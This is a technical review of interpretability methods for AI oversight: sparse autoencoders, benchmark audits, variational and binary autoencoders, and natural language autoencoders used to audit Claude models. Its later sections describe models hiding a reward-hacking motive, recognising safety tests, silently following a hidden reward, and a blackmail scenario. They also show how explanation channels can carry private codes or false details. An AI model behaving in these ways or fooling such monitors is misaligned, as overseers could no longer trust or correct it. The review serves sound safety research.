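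In this example, compressing the code further by making it sparser increases the advantage of merging concepts, which is the opposite of what SAE users hope for. If only one latent can be active at a time, the error of the best single-concept dictionary rises to 0.40, because it has to drop i or k whenever both are present. The error with the joint latent rises only to 0.30, so the gap doubles from 0.05 to 0.10.

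A larger dictionary helps but doesn't remove the incentive. Three single-concept latents reconstruct everything at a rate of 1.00. Adding a fourth latent for "i and j together" keeps the error at zero and lowers the rate to 0.80. The same incentive creates extra latents in Ayonrinde and colleagues' example.

The joint latent would be easy to misread. Whenever it activates, i is present, but i also occurs without j in 15% of inputs (43% of the inputs that contain i), and then no latent indicates it. If i were a sign of fraud and j a mention of money, an overseer who labelled this latent "fraud" would miss every fraud in which money wasn't mentioned.

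Mencattini and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs on artificial data with 20 concepts in six dimensions, adding a penalty on mixing concepts. Single-concept features again came with higher rate or higher distortion. Twenty directions can't all be at right angles in six dimensions, so the pattern doesn't depend entirely on assuming that they are. The paper concludes that reducing polysemanticity without raising either requires different training data, but the evidence supports this only for SAEs that are already the best possible for their rate and distortion. Delisle and Tan's results suggest that SAEs trained in practice may have room to improve, since a small extra penalty made the top latents far more reproducible with almost no downside.

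### Whether the benchmarks or the test of them is at fault

Mencattini and colleagues used their theory to check the scores in *SAEBench*. They argue that if a score measures polysemanticity, SAEs with less freedom should look more polysemantic. They compared pairs in which one SAE had no more active latents and no more error than the other, and less of at least one. A pair is a violation if the SAE with less freedom appeared less polysemantic. Guessing would give a violation rate of 0.5. They also calculated a rank correlation over all the SAEs, which should be close to 1 for a good measure. The table gives some of their results on Gemma.

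| Score | Violations, TopK | Correlation, TopK | Violations, ReLU | Correlation, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.89 | −0.68 | 0.99 | −0.63 |
| Unlearning | 0.76 | −0.54 | 0.79 | −0.43 |
| TPP | 0.53 | +0.13 | 0.86 | −0.49 |
| Absorption | 0.48 | +0.18 | 0.77 | −0.23 |
| Sparse probing | 0.35 | +0.19 | 0.71 | −0.30 |

ReLU SAEs are the basic kind, trained with a penalty on the sum of the latents. Automated interpretability did worst, even though it takes the most compute of the scores. In 89% of the TopK pairs, the SAE with the tighter budget had the more interpretable latents, the reverse of what Mencattini and colleagues expected. They conclude that the existing scores don't reliably track polysemanticity.

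This result arises because the monotonicity theorem concerns the least polysemantic SAE possible within a given budget, while the audit compares pairs of SAEs produced by training. Training optimizes for low error and sparsity, so a looser budget doesn't necessarily produce an SAE that separates concepts better. The toy assumptions don't explain the result, since the theorem doesn't use them.

Even a perfect measure of polysemanticity could fail the audit. In the three-concept example, a poor dictionary might have one latent for j and another that activates when either i or k is present. Its error is 0.50, its rate is 0.90 and its polysemanticity is 0.25. The dictionary with separate latents for i and k is better on all three, with an error of 0.30, a rate of 0.70 and a polysemanticity of 0. The audit would count this pair as a violation even though every number is correct.

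Dictionary size may explain many of the violations. Among SAEs of the same size and design, fewer active latents normally mean higher error, so few pairs would qualify for the comparison. Pairs in which one SAE has both fewer active latents and lower error are more likely to differ in size. Larger dictionaries reconstruct better and get higher automated interpretability scores, so comparing across sizes would by itself produce violations. The theorem applies to a fixed class of SAEs, but Mencattini and colleagues don't say whether they compared only SAEs of equal size.

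Automated interpretability measures how well a description predicts a latent's activity, which is different from measuring polysemanticity. A description such as "i and j together" could predict the joint latent's activity perfectly, so the latent would get the top score despite combining two concepts. This does no harm if the description states the combination accurately, but it is a problem if the overseer has to detect i alone.

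In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested the scores without relying on this theorem. Chanin repeated each evaluation on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracked the scores during training, and compared them with the ground truth on artificial data with 16,384 known features.

TPP and SCR failed badly. Both scores could fall during training, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better. On the artificial data, TPP at its usual setting had almost no correlation with how well an SAE had recovered the true features. A perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Sparse probing did much better, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.9 on most tasks involving features the SAEs had room to learn. A version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5 was the most reliable score overall. Sparse probing also had the fewest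 violations for TopK SAEs in Mencattini and colleagues' audit, so the two studies agree on the best of the scores they both examined.

Experiments with artificial features can't show whether the automated interpretability score measures the right thing, because those features have no meaning to describe in words. Chanin could show only that the score was repeatable, with a standard deviation of 0.004 around an average of 0.839. The strongest evidence against relying on the score is that SAEs with nearly random directions and models with random weights score almost as well as trained ones. The high violation rate adds little to this case.

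Even the better scores are too noisy for fine comparisons. When Chanin trained four similar versions of the Matryoshka SAE from three random seeds each, a different version ranked first for each seed on many scores, including the original sparse probing score with a single latent. The larger version of sparse probing could detect small differences, but it requires labelled examples of every concept it tests. An overseer can use it to check whether an SAE has a latent for a known concern, such as toxic language, but not whether the descriptions of the thousands of other latents are accurate.

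## Putting the KL term into a sparse autoencoder

Adding noise and a KL penalty to an SAE would limit how much information its latents carry, as well as how many are active. It would also test whether the pressures that sometimes separate factors in images can separate concepts in a language model's activations. Baker and Li (2025) ran this test in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, which they substantially revised in November 2026. The results below come from the revised version unless stated otherwise.

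### Why noise was supposed to help

Suppose a dictionary contains two latents with almost the same direction and meaning. Without noise, tiny differences between activations can determine which one the encoder uses. Noise blurs both latents' values, so the decoder can't rely on such small differences and gains little from having both. Training should then merge them or move them apart. In an August 2025 post that preceded the paper, Baker, Li and colleagues (2025) described this as pressure on features not to overlap.

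Baker and Li tested the idea on a language model with a single transformer layer, using a dictionary of 2,048 latents. Their variational sparse autoencoder (vSAE) processes each activation as follows:

1. The encoder gives each latent a mean μ. The standard deviation σ is either fixed at 1 or also chosen by the encoder.
2. The program draws a value for each latent by adding noise of that size to the mean.
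3. A TopK step keeps the 256 largest values and sets the rest to zero.
4. The decoder multiplies each remaining value by its latent's direction and adds up the results.

The loss is

loss = squared error + beta × (sum of the latents' KL divergences from a standard normal prior)

They trained each version from 13 random seeds to allow for luck.

### With fixed noise, beta is a size penalty

When σ is fixed at 1, most of the KL formula for a latent cancels out:

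KL = ½ (μ² + 1 − ln 1 − 1) = ½ μ²

This adds up to half the squared length of the code over all the latents. Beta then only penalises large values, which an ordinary SAE could do without any probability theory. Baker and Li confirmed this by turning off the sampling and comparing the vSAE with a TopK SAE that had a penalty on squared activations. Five implementation details accounted for the entire gap between the two models.

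A squared penalty does not make a code sparse. If a concept has strength x and nothing else is present, the best value for its latent is x / (1 + beta/2). With beta at 1, a strength of 2 becomes 1.33 and a strength of 0.1 becomes 0.07, but neither becomes zero. This fits the early experiments of Baker and colleagues, who found the KL term alone too weak to produce sparsity and had to add the TopK step.

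The penalty also favours duplicates. One latent with a value of 2 has a KL of 2 nats, while two identical latents with a value of 1 each have a total KL of 1 nat and give the same reconstruction. Any pressure to merge duplicates therefore has to come from the noise, and the KL term works against it. Baker and colleagues judged from plots of the latents that a higher KL weight produced dense, distributed codes and a lower weight produced sparse, selective ones. A squared penalty should have this effect, although someone raising beta would hope for the opposite.

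### Learned noise breaks the selection

An encoder that sets σ itself can make important latents precise and leave the others noisy, as in a real VAE. In Baker and Li's experiments, letting the encoder set σ made the reconstructions much worse. The fraction of variance explained fell from 0.900 to 0.329 at a beta of 0.0001, and to zero by a beta of 0.01.

Removing the KL penalty recovered only 3.9% of the lost reconstruction. Baker and Li attribute the rest of the loss to noise from sampling, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether limiting information helps to separate concepts.

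They found the cause by passing a token through the same trained model twice and comparing the two sets of 256 selected latents. They measured overlap as the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in at least one. In one run, the overlap was 0.109, or about 50 shared latents. Two sets picked at random would share 32, for an overlap of 0.067. Across the models they tested, the overlap ranged from 0.075 to 0.29, so even the most stable selection shared fewer than half its latents between passes.

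This happens because the noise is much larger than the gap between the last latent selected and the first one left out. Suppose those two latents have means of 0.50 and 0.49, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3. The latent with the lower mean then gets the higher value 49% of the time. Inactive latents also get selected. Even if the 1,792 latents below the cutoff all had a mean of zero, noise would push about 86 of them above 0.50 on each pass.

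The KL term makes this worse because it pushes unused latents to match the prior. An unused latent is zero in an ordinary SAE, but here its value is random noise. If all 2,048 latents were unused, the top 256 would be those that happened to exceed about 1.15. A latent that carries information about the input would need a mean well above that to be selected reliably, and a larger mean increases the KL penalty.

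A list of active concepts that changes each time the model processes the same token would be almost useless to an overseer. Turning off the noise during inspection would make the list repeatable, but the decoder would still have been trained on largely random selections.

Baker and Li also tried JumpReLU, which keeps every latent above a learned threshold instead of a fixed number. Noise pushes values across the threshold in both directions, so the model failed to hold its target number of active latents. Among models with the same sparsity, those with more stable selections did not reconstruct better (the correlation was −0.55), so unstable selection can't fully explain JumpReLU's results.

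These results cover one very small language model and one way of combining noise with selection. Choosing the latents from their means and adding noise afterwards would select the same latents on every pass, though it might also remove some of the pressure on near-duplicates. Another option, which Baker and Li suggest trying, is a prior that allows latents to be truly off. *Learning Sparse Sentence Encoding without Supervision* (2020) uses such a prior in a text VAE. This "spike-and-slab" prior mixes a standard normal distribution with a very narrow spike at zero:

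p(z) = (1 − γ) × standard normal + γ × spike at zero

Here γ is the share of the spike. An unused latent can match the spike instead of filling up with noise.

### How the conclusion changed

The August 2025 post concluded that the KL term and sampling worsened performance without improving interpretability. An earlier version of the paper was more positive. It reported that the vSAE beat an ordinary SAE on two *SAEBench* scores, SCR and TPP, and concluded that sampling organised features more coherently, but at an "unacceptable cost" because most of the dictionary went unused. In one test, 1,227 of the vSAE's latents were ever active, compared with 6,970 of the ordinary SAE's.

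The evidence for the positive part of that conclusion was weak. SCR and TPP are the two scores that failed badly in Chanin's tests. On TPP, removing the vSAE's latents for a concept had fewer side effects but also less of the intended effect, so its better selectivity may partly reflect a weaker intervention. The earlier paper also relied on two-dimensional maps in which the vSAE's latents looked more spread out. The August post had measured the directions themselves and found the vSAE's slightly more alike when 64 latents were active, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0058 compared with 0.0001. Both numbers are tiny, but the difference is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

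In the earlier version, Baker and Li credited the KL term with the better scores because they thought sampling was unlikely to have caused them. The revised version shows that sampling has large effects of its own and describes the benchmark results as coming from a single pair of trained models. The revised version doesn't rule out that the KL term caused the unused latents, since the 3.9% figure concerns reconstruction.

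In the beta-VAE trained on simple shapes, unused latents were helpful because they left an observer with less to read. Roy, Misra and Singh (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, treat them as a bad sign. They trained a VAE on images with an SAE of 8,192 latents attached to one of its internal layers, and used TopK to gradually reduce the number of active SAE latents from 500 to 50. By the end, 34% of the SAE's latents were dead on the simple shapes and 63% on a set of rendered 3D scenes. With a penalty on the sum of the latents instead of TopK, the figures were 42% and 91%. Training for another 100 passes through the data revived almost none of the dead latents.

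Over the same period, the VAE's disentanglement score stayed roughly stable. Roy and colleagues call this a paradox, but there is no strong reason for the score and the number of dead latents to move together, because the score describes the VAE's ten latents and the dead latents belong to an SAE reading a different layer. A dead latent also doesn't necessarily mean that a concept was lost. A better measure is how many SAE latents closely track a known factor, but the paper reports this number inconsistently, giving both 1,188 and 328 for the simple shapes at 50 active latents. The results do show that a good score for a VAE's code does not guarantee a healthy SAE inside the same model.

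### Using the noise as a switch

*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines a VAE with an SAE without a separate selection step. It addresses the tendency of ordinary VAEs to use the same latents for all inputs. An unused VAE latent is full of noise, and a linear decoder can block that noise only by setting the latent's weights to zero. Because the decoder uses the same weights for every input, this blocks the latent for all of them. An SAE, by contrast, can use a latent for Chinese text and leave it at zero otherwise.

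Their model, VAEase, changes one thing. Before the decoder reads a latent's sampled value z, the program multiplies it by 1 − σ:

value passed to the decoder = (1 − σ) × z

If a latent is unused, its σ is close to 1, so the product is close to zero and the noise nearly disappears. A latent in use has a small σ and passes through almost unchanged. With a mean of 2 and a σ of 0.1, the decoder receives about 1.8, with noise of 0.09. The encoder can set σ separately for every input. Giving σ to the decoder as an extra input would not work, because σ has no noise and the decoder could learn to read the data from it and ignore z.

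Lu and colleagues proved that, for data lying on several smooth surfaces, the best VAEase solution uses exactly as many latents for each surface as that surface has dimensions. The proof assumes that the decoder's variance approaches zero and that the model has at least as many latents as the surfaces have dimensions in total. They tested this on artificial data from three flat surfaces with four dimensions each. VAEase used four or five latents per surface, and the SAEs used seven to eleven. The ordinary VAE used 13 for each, close to the 12 needed to cover all three surfaces at once, as their account of its weakness predicts.

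They then trained the models on about 2.1 million activations from a Pythia language model. Lower is better in both columns.

| Model | Reconstruction error | Average number of active latents |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, penalty on the sum | 46.2 | 38.2 |
| SAE, logarithmic penalty | 45.1 | 58.2 |
| SAE, TopK | 45.1 | 30.0 |
| Ordinary VAE | 48.0 | 87.9 |
| VAEase | 39.5 | 22.5 |

VAEase beat every other model on both measures. This is good evidence that noise and sparsity can coexist on real activations, and that Baker and Li's failure came from how they combined the two. However, nobody has compared the two designs directly. Lu and colleagues also used only 300 latents for 512-dimensional activations, which is too few to give each feature its own direction if the activations contain superposition.

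They did not test whether the latents were interpretable, and assumed that a code with fewer active latents is easier to explain. This assumption is risky because, as Mencattini and colleagues' example shows, merging two concepts into one latent can lower both the error and the number of active latents. VAEase also has no beta. It learns the decoder's variance during training, and this variance controls the trade-off as beta would, so the data determine the trade-off and an overseer cannot adjust it directly.

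### Latents of one bit

Another way to limit the information in a latent is to restrict the values it can take. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes every latent either 0 or 1 and penalises the entropy of the latents over a batch of activations. A latent that is active half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, and one active 1% of the time has only 0.08 bits, so the penalty favours latents that rarely fire. Entropy is closer to a true rate than the number of active latents is, and it doesn't require noise.

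Cho and colleagues report that their method produced more interpretable features than any method they compared it with. Binary latents also prevent what happened in Cunningham's experiment, where an autoencoder stored extra digits in small variations around 0 and 1. But a single bit can't record how strongly a concept is present. A binary code would need several latents to represent the nesting depth that Gao and colleagues' bracket-counting circuit stored in one number.

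## Natural language autoencoders: activations compressed into English

In the methods described so far, the code is a list of numbers, and someone still has to work out what each number means. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the code is English text instead. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the method, which Anthropic developed and has used to audit Claude models before release.

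### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer reads one activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it, called an explanation. The reconstructor reads only the explanation and tries to reproduce the activation. In autoencoder terms, the verbalizer is the encoder, the explanation is the code and the reconstructor is the decoder.

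The model under study stays the same. The program takes an activation from one of the model's middle or later layers, rescales it to a fixed length, and inserts it into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a token's embedding. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the explanation inside a fixed prompt, and a learned linear map (plus a constant) converts its state at the last token into the reconstruction. The map is necessary because, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, that state comes from reading a description and not the original text.

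A plain copy of the model has never received an activation in place of a token, so it writes nonsense when given one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both networks on examples, a step called a warm start. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text that stop at a random point and asked which features a language model would use to predict what comes next. They then trained the verbalizer to write Claude's answer from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor to produce that activation from the answer. Claude received only the text, so its answers are guesses about what a model might represent.

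After the warm start, each training step works as follows:

1. The verbalizer writes several explanations for each activation in a batch.
2. The reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each explanation, and the program adjusts it to reduce the squared error.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write explanations that led to a low error.

The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because it outputs words, and gradients can't pass through the choice of a word as they can through the noise in a VAE.

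The program also rescales the reconstruction, so the score depends only on the directions of the two vectors and not on any information in the activation's length. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) writes the error as 2 × (1 − cosine similarity), so a cosine similarity of 0.9 gives an error of 0.2.

### Reconstruction and cost

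The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and reached 0.6 to 0.8 in the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated. It rises roughly with the logarithm of training steps, so each doubling of training adds about the same amount.

Reinforcement learning raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 for Gemma-3-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model. This took a day and a half on two machines with eight H100 processors each, or about 576 processor-hours, not counting the warm start. In *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, ceselder reports a rise from 0.53 to about 0.78 for another model of that size. An overseer may not need a new NLA for every version of a model, since Blasi Núñez and colleagues reused Anthropic's on lightly fine-tuned models and saw a noticeable loss only with the largest model.

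Reading activations also takes a lot of compute. Each explanation takes about 500 tokens, so covering every position in a 10,000-token transcript would require about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover longer transcripts in full. An overseer therefore has to choose which positions to read, and could miss something elsewhere.

The explanations also became more informative during training. On five tasks where the researchers could anticipate what an activation should contain, scores rose for all three Claude models they tested, though on one task the gain was only from 83% to 86%. A language model given the original text would probably do well on all five, so these tasks measure progress in training but not what an NLA adds to reading the transcript.

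### A KL penalty with a different job

Nothing in the reconstruction error requires the text to be readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore include a KL penalty in the verbalizer's reward:

reward = −log(reconstruction error) − beta × KL(current verbalizer ‖ warm-started verbalizer)

This looks like the beta-VAE loss with the signs reversed, except that the KL term compares the verbalizer with its warm-started version rather than with a fixed prior. The warm-started version receives the same activation, and its text also varies with the activation.

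Suppose there are two equally common activations, and the warm-started verbalizer always writes "dog" for one and "cat" for the other. If training leaves this unchanged, the KL penalty is zero, but the text still carries one bit (0.69 nats) of information about the activation. If the penalty were instead measured against a fixed prior that gives each word a probability of one half, the same behaviour would have a KL of 0.69 nats. The verbalizer could reduce this to zero only by choosing the word at random, which would remove the information.

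| | Beta-VAE | NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Code | A list of noisy numbers | English text |
| Reference for the KL term | A fixed prior | The warm-started verbalizer, reading the same activation |
| Meaning of zero KL | The code carries no information | Reinforcement learning has not changed the verbalizer |
| What limits the information | The KL term | The number of tokens |

The rate in a VAE is an upper bound on the information in the code, but only if the reference ignores the input. The reference in an NLA depends on the input, so the KL term is not a rate, and raising its weight would not compress the code further. The term is meant to protect the style of the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that it kept the explanations fluent, although the quality of the writing still declined steadily during training.

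Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied the same method to the open model Qwen3-8B. They set the weight of the KL term to 0.01, measured the divergence from each run's starting checkpoint, and separately capped explanations at 150 tokens.

Chalnev independently developed a closely related method, cycle-consistent activation oracles, with a penalty more like a VAE's. The penalty is the KL divergence between the verbalizer and the original language model, which sees only the text generated so far, not the activation. Because the original model acts as a fixed prior over text, the average KL limits how much the text can reveal about the activation. However, Chalnev added the penalty to keep the output coherent, not to control the rate.

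### Tokens as the rate

An explanation can't hold more information than its tokens can encode. Shao and colleagues used an upper estimate of about 18 bits per token for their text generator. At that rate, 500 tokens could hold about 9,000 bits, and 150 tokens about 2,700. Readable English uses only a small part of this capacity, because most sequences of tokens are nonsense. The KL penalty favours fluent text, so it may indirectly reduce the information in an explanation, but it doesn't set a limit on the amount.

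A token limit favors explanations that leave out anything that doesn't help the reconstructor. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a test with Anthropic's code and a limit of 150 tokens. Every example in the warm start ended with the statement that Carthage must be destroyed, and the verbalizer learned to add this statement to every explanation. Reinforcement learning removed it completely in fewer than 100 iterations, probably because the statement used tokens without distinguishing one activation from another.

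The closest counterpart to beta is a penalty on each explanation token. *NLA explanations can be shortened* reports results for several such penalties on Qwen3-8B. A penalty of 0.001 per token made explanations 28% shorter with almost no change in FVE, and a penalty of 0.002 made them about 40% shorter while lowering FVE by only 0.015. Much of a normal explanation may therefore add little to reconstruction, although some of the reduction in length came from terser wording. A mistake kept the reconstructor fixed during these runs, but repeating two of them with the mistake corrected gave similar results.

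At the highest penalty, 0.03, the explanation was usually just a few words repeated from the end of the text. The images of simple shapes showed a similar pattern, where a model with few nats encoded position first because position affected the most pixels. The last words of a text have a large effect on the activation, so an NLA with few tokens keeps them. An overseer can already see those words in the transcript, and would lose whatever the explanation might have revealed about the model's plans or suspicions.

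### Garbled text, private codes and copying

In early experiments without the warm start, the text in some runs became garbled even though the FVE was increasing. The reconstructor had learned to decode text that a person couldn't read, so the problem couldn't be detected from the FVE.

Fluent text could also contain a private code. Suppose the verbalizer writes about a wedding whenever the original text is about a court case. If the reconstructor learns this rule, it can rebuild the activation, but a human reader would think the original text was about a wedding.

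Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by shuffling the points in each explanation, paraphrasing them, or translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. This is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, but weaker evidence against codes like the wedding example, because a French sentence about a wedding would still signal to the reconstructor that the text was about a court case.

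In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found codes of this second kind in small models. The training texts came from templates, so Dingeto knew every fact in them. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to rely on false statements by the verbalizer. A separate reconstructor, not trained on that verbalizer's explanations, could use the true statements but could make little use of the false ones. This suggests that the original verbalizer and reconstructor had developed their own convention.

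Dingeto found a different problem in Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing a specific claim with a false alternative made the reconstruction detectably worse for only about 2% of claims. The test isn't very sensitive, so the true share is probably higher. But paraphrasing the text did little harm to the reconstruction, while masking the content words made it much worse, which suggests that the reconstruction depends mostly on the general topic.

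The verbalizer could also get a good score by copying the original text, since that text produced the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some copied sentences, but they argue that full copying is impossible because explanations have fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts are longer.

A short quotation can be enough for a high score, though. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. By comparison, an NLA that reads activations from 12 consecutive positions reached about 0.8. Its explanations quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard design. This NLA did about as well as the standard design on most of their other tests, so the copying doesn't seem to have done much harm yet. Still, an FVE of 0.6 or 0.7 is weak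 evidence that an explanation describes anything beyond the last few words.

### False details

NLAs often invent details. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, an explanation named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. For the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives these rates of accurate claims about the text:

| Type of claim | Accurate |
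|---|---|
| Theme | 64% |
| Named person, place or thing | 28% |
| Specific detail | 24% |

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading explanations for their themes. They also give more weight to claims that recur at several nearby positions, because these are more likely to be true. Deleting true claims hurts the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference is too noisy to check a single claim. These findings concern claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the original. They may not hold for claims about the model's internal reasoning, which nobody can check in the same way.

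Better reconstruction doesn't reliably make explanations more accurate. In one experiment, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* replaced Claude's warm-start answers with deliberately false ones:

| Warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Accurate claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answers | 0.61 | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False answers | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The two NLAs had nearly the same reconstruction score, although one made accurate claims about ten times as often as the other. Even with the normal warm start, accuracy fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. The false answers usually still quoted the text's last word correctly, which may explain much of the score. The experiment used one fairly small model and limited data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in their larger models. But the Opus 4.6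 NLA was far more accurate despite a lower FVE of 0.61, so the score is also a poor guide for choosing between NLAs.

Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by rewarding accuracy directly. When they used this reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and hedged. Using it only for a final 50 iterations improved accuracy with little increase in vagueness. The judge scoring the claims compared them with the text and its likely continuations, and ignored any claims it couldn't check. The reward therefore gives no direct incentive to be accurate about the model's hidden reasoning, which is what an overseer most needs to know about.

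### Auditing Claude Opus 4.6

The audit cases show that NLAs can help despite these errors. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case where it answered in Russian, the explanations mentioned Russian even before the user mentioned vodka. They suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

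This led the auditors to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They then found such examples in the training data. This strongly supports the hypothesis because it doesn't depend on trusting the NLA.

In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that instead of the tool. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active before the tool call, and it influenced the answer more than the tool's result did.

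Researchers can also use the reconstructor to test an explanation by editing it. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme after "grab it", explanations suggested that it planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. When they scaled this difference up enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

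This is evidence that the model uses something related to the explanation, but the edit worked only about half the time, and the edited text contained the word "mouse". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6.

A second editing test avoids the problem of the repeated word. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when it was steered in a random direction. However, the original behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

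### Signs that a model recognises a test

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them and changes its behaviour. To detect such recognition, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if any explanation suggested that the model recognised a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this method flagged 16% of responses in a test of destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned suspecting a test there. It flagged 26% of responses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% in real conversations.

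No one can observe directly whether a model believes it is in a test, so the researchers tried three indirect checks:

- They compared tests with real use.
- They rewrote test prompts to look more realistic.
- They steered the model towards or away from a representation of being in a test.

The rates moved in the expected direction each time, though some of the differences after rewriting were within the noise. The first two checks can't fully separate a model's belief from the style of the prompt, because a verbalizer might write "benchmark" just because the prompt looks like a typical exam question. Steering avoids this problem, but it shows only that the NLA responds to the representation when researchers add it.

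The method also missed clear cases. On a test in which Claude could blackmail an engineer, Claude said it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected that suspicion. This was partly because only 50 tokens were sampled from a long response, but explanations of tokens right next to the statement also omitted the suspicion. If an NLA doesn't detect suspicion, that is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't recognised a test.

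### Finding a hidden motive

The researchers know the right answer in the auditing benchmark because Anthropic trained the target, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score responses during training. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 such flaws, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. The model learned to exploit 47 of them and to conceal its reason for doing so.

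An AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, investigated this model and succeeded if it found the common cause of the odd behaviours. According to Anthropic, it succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA, even without access to the training data, and less than 3% of the time without an NLA, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for the motive behind them.

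This is better evidence than a plausible explanation because the auditor had to reach a correct conclusion, though it still failed at least 85% of the time. The choice of layer mattered a great deal, since explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific habits but not the motive. When the auditor could search all the training data, it succeeded more often with an NLA. The NLA provided no benefit when the auditor could search only the pretraining documents, which included the ones about the fictional study, because it did well by searching alone.

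The NLA also started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the fictional study. The verbalizer may have drawn some of this knowledge from its own weights instead of from the activation. The explanation would still help an auditor find out what the model has learned, but it would be a less reliable record of what the model was using at that moment.

### Chalnev's more sceptical results

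Chalnev trained a verbalizer and a reconstructor on activations from the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, with a limit of 128 tokens. The warm start used questions about activations and predictions of nearby tokens instead of Claude's summaries. The descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time.

Chalnev doesn't take this as evidence that the descriptions were good. One text was about Alice giving apples to Bob, but its description was about Sarah giving away marbles. The description kept the structure of the event and replaced the details, much like the explanations from Anthropic's NLAs. Identifying an activation is also easier than describing it correctly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) found that explanations helped monitors identify activations far more than they helped them tell true accounts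 from false ones.

Chalnev also compared the descriptions with linear probes, which are simple classifiers each trained on the activations to answer one question. Probes did better on all six classification tasks. For sentiment, the probe was right 88.5% of the time at the last token, while a reader of the descriptions was right 72.5% of the time. On multiplication and similar problems with two-digit answers, none of 50 descriptions contained the exact answer, and only about half contained its first digit. A probe recovered the first digit every time, so the information was in the activation but often missing from the text.

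Even a correct answer in a description might not have come from the activation, because the verbalizer could recognise the problem and solve it while writing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but expect a verbalizer that sees only one activation to be less able to do this than a model with the full text. Chalnev's system was smaller and had a different warm start, so better training may close part of the gap. For now, an overseer who knows exactly what to ask will usually do better with a probe. An NLA is more useful when the overseer doesn't yet know what to look for, as when the explanations first pointed to Russian.

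## Whether readers of the explanations can tell true accounts from false ones

An explanation is useful to an overseer if it helps them reject accounts of the model that sound right but are wrong. NLA training doesn't reward this directly, because it scores how well the reconstructor rebuilds one activation from one explanation, without comparing a true account of that activation with a false one. Denamganaï proved that a good reconstruction score can't guarantee that explanations help overseers in this way, and then tested whether they do in two open models.

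### A score that ignores what the words mean

The proof generalises the example of a verbalizer that writes about a wedding whenever the original text is about a court case. It starts with any NLA and a rule, σ, that replaces each possible explanation with another. The rule must be reversible, so no two explanations can have the same replacement. For example, it might swap weddings and court cases and leave all other text unchanged.

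1. The original verbalizer V turns an activation into an explanation z, and the original reconstructor R turns z into a reconstruction.
2. A new verbalizer does what V does and then applies the rule, so it writes σ(z).
3. A new reconstructor first reverses the rule, which recovers z, and then does what R does.
4. For every activation, the new pair therefore produces the same reconstruction as the original pair.

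In symbols, (R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V.

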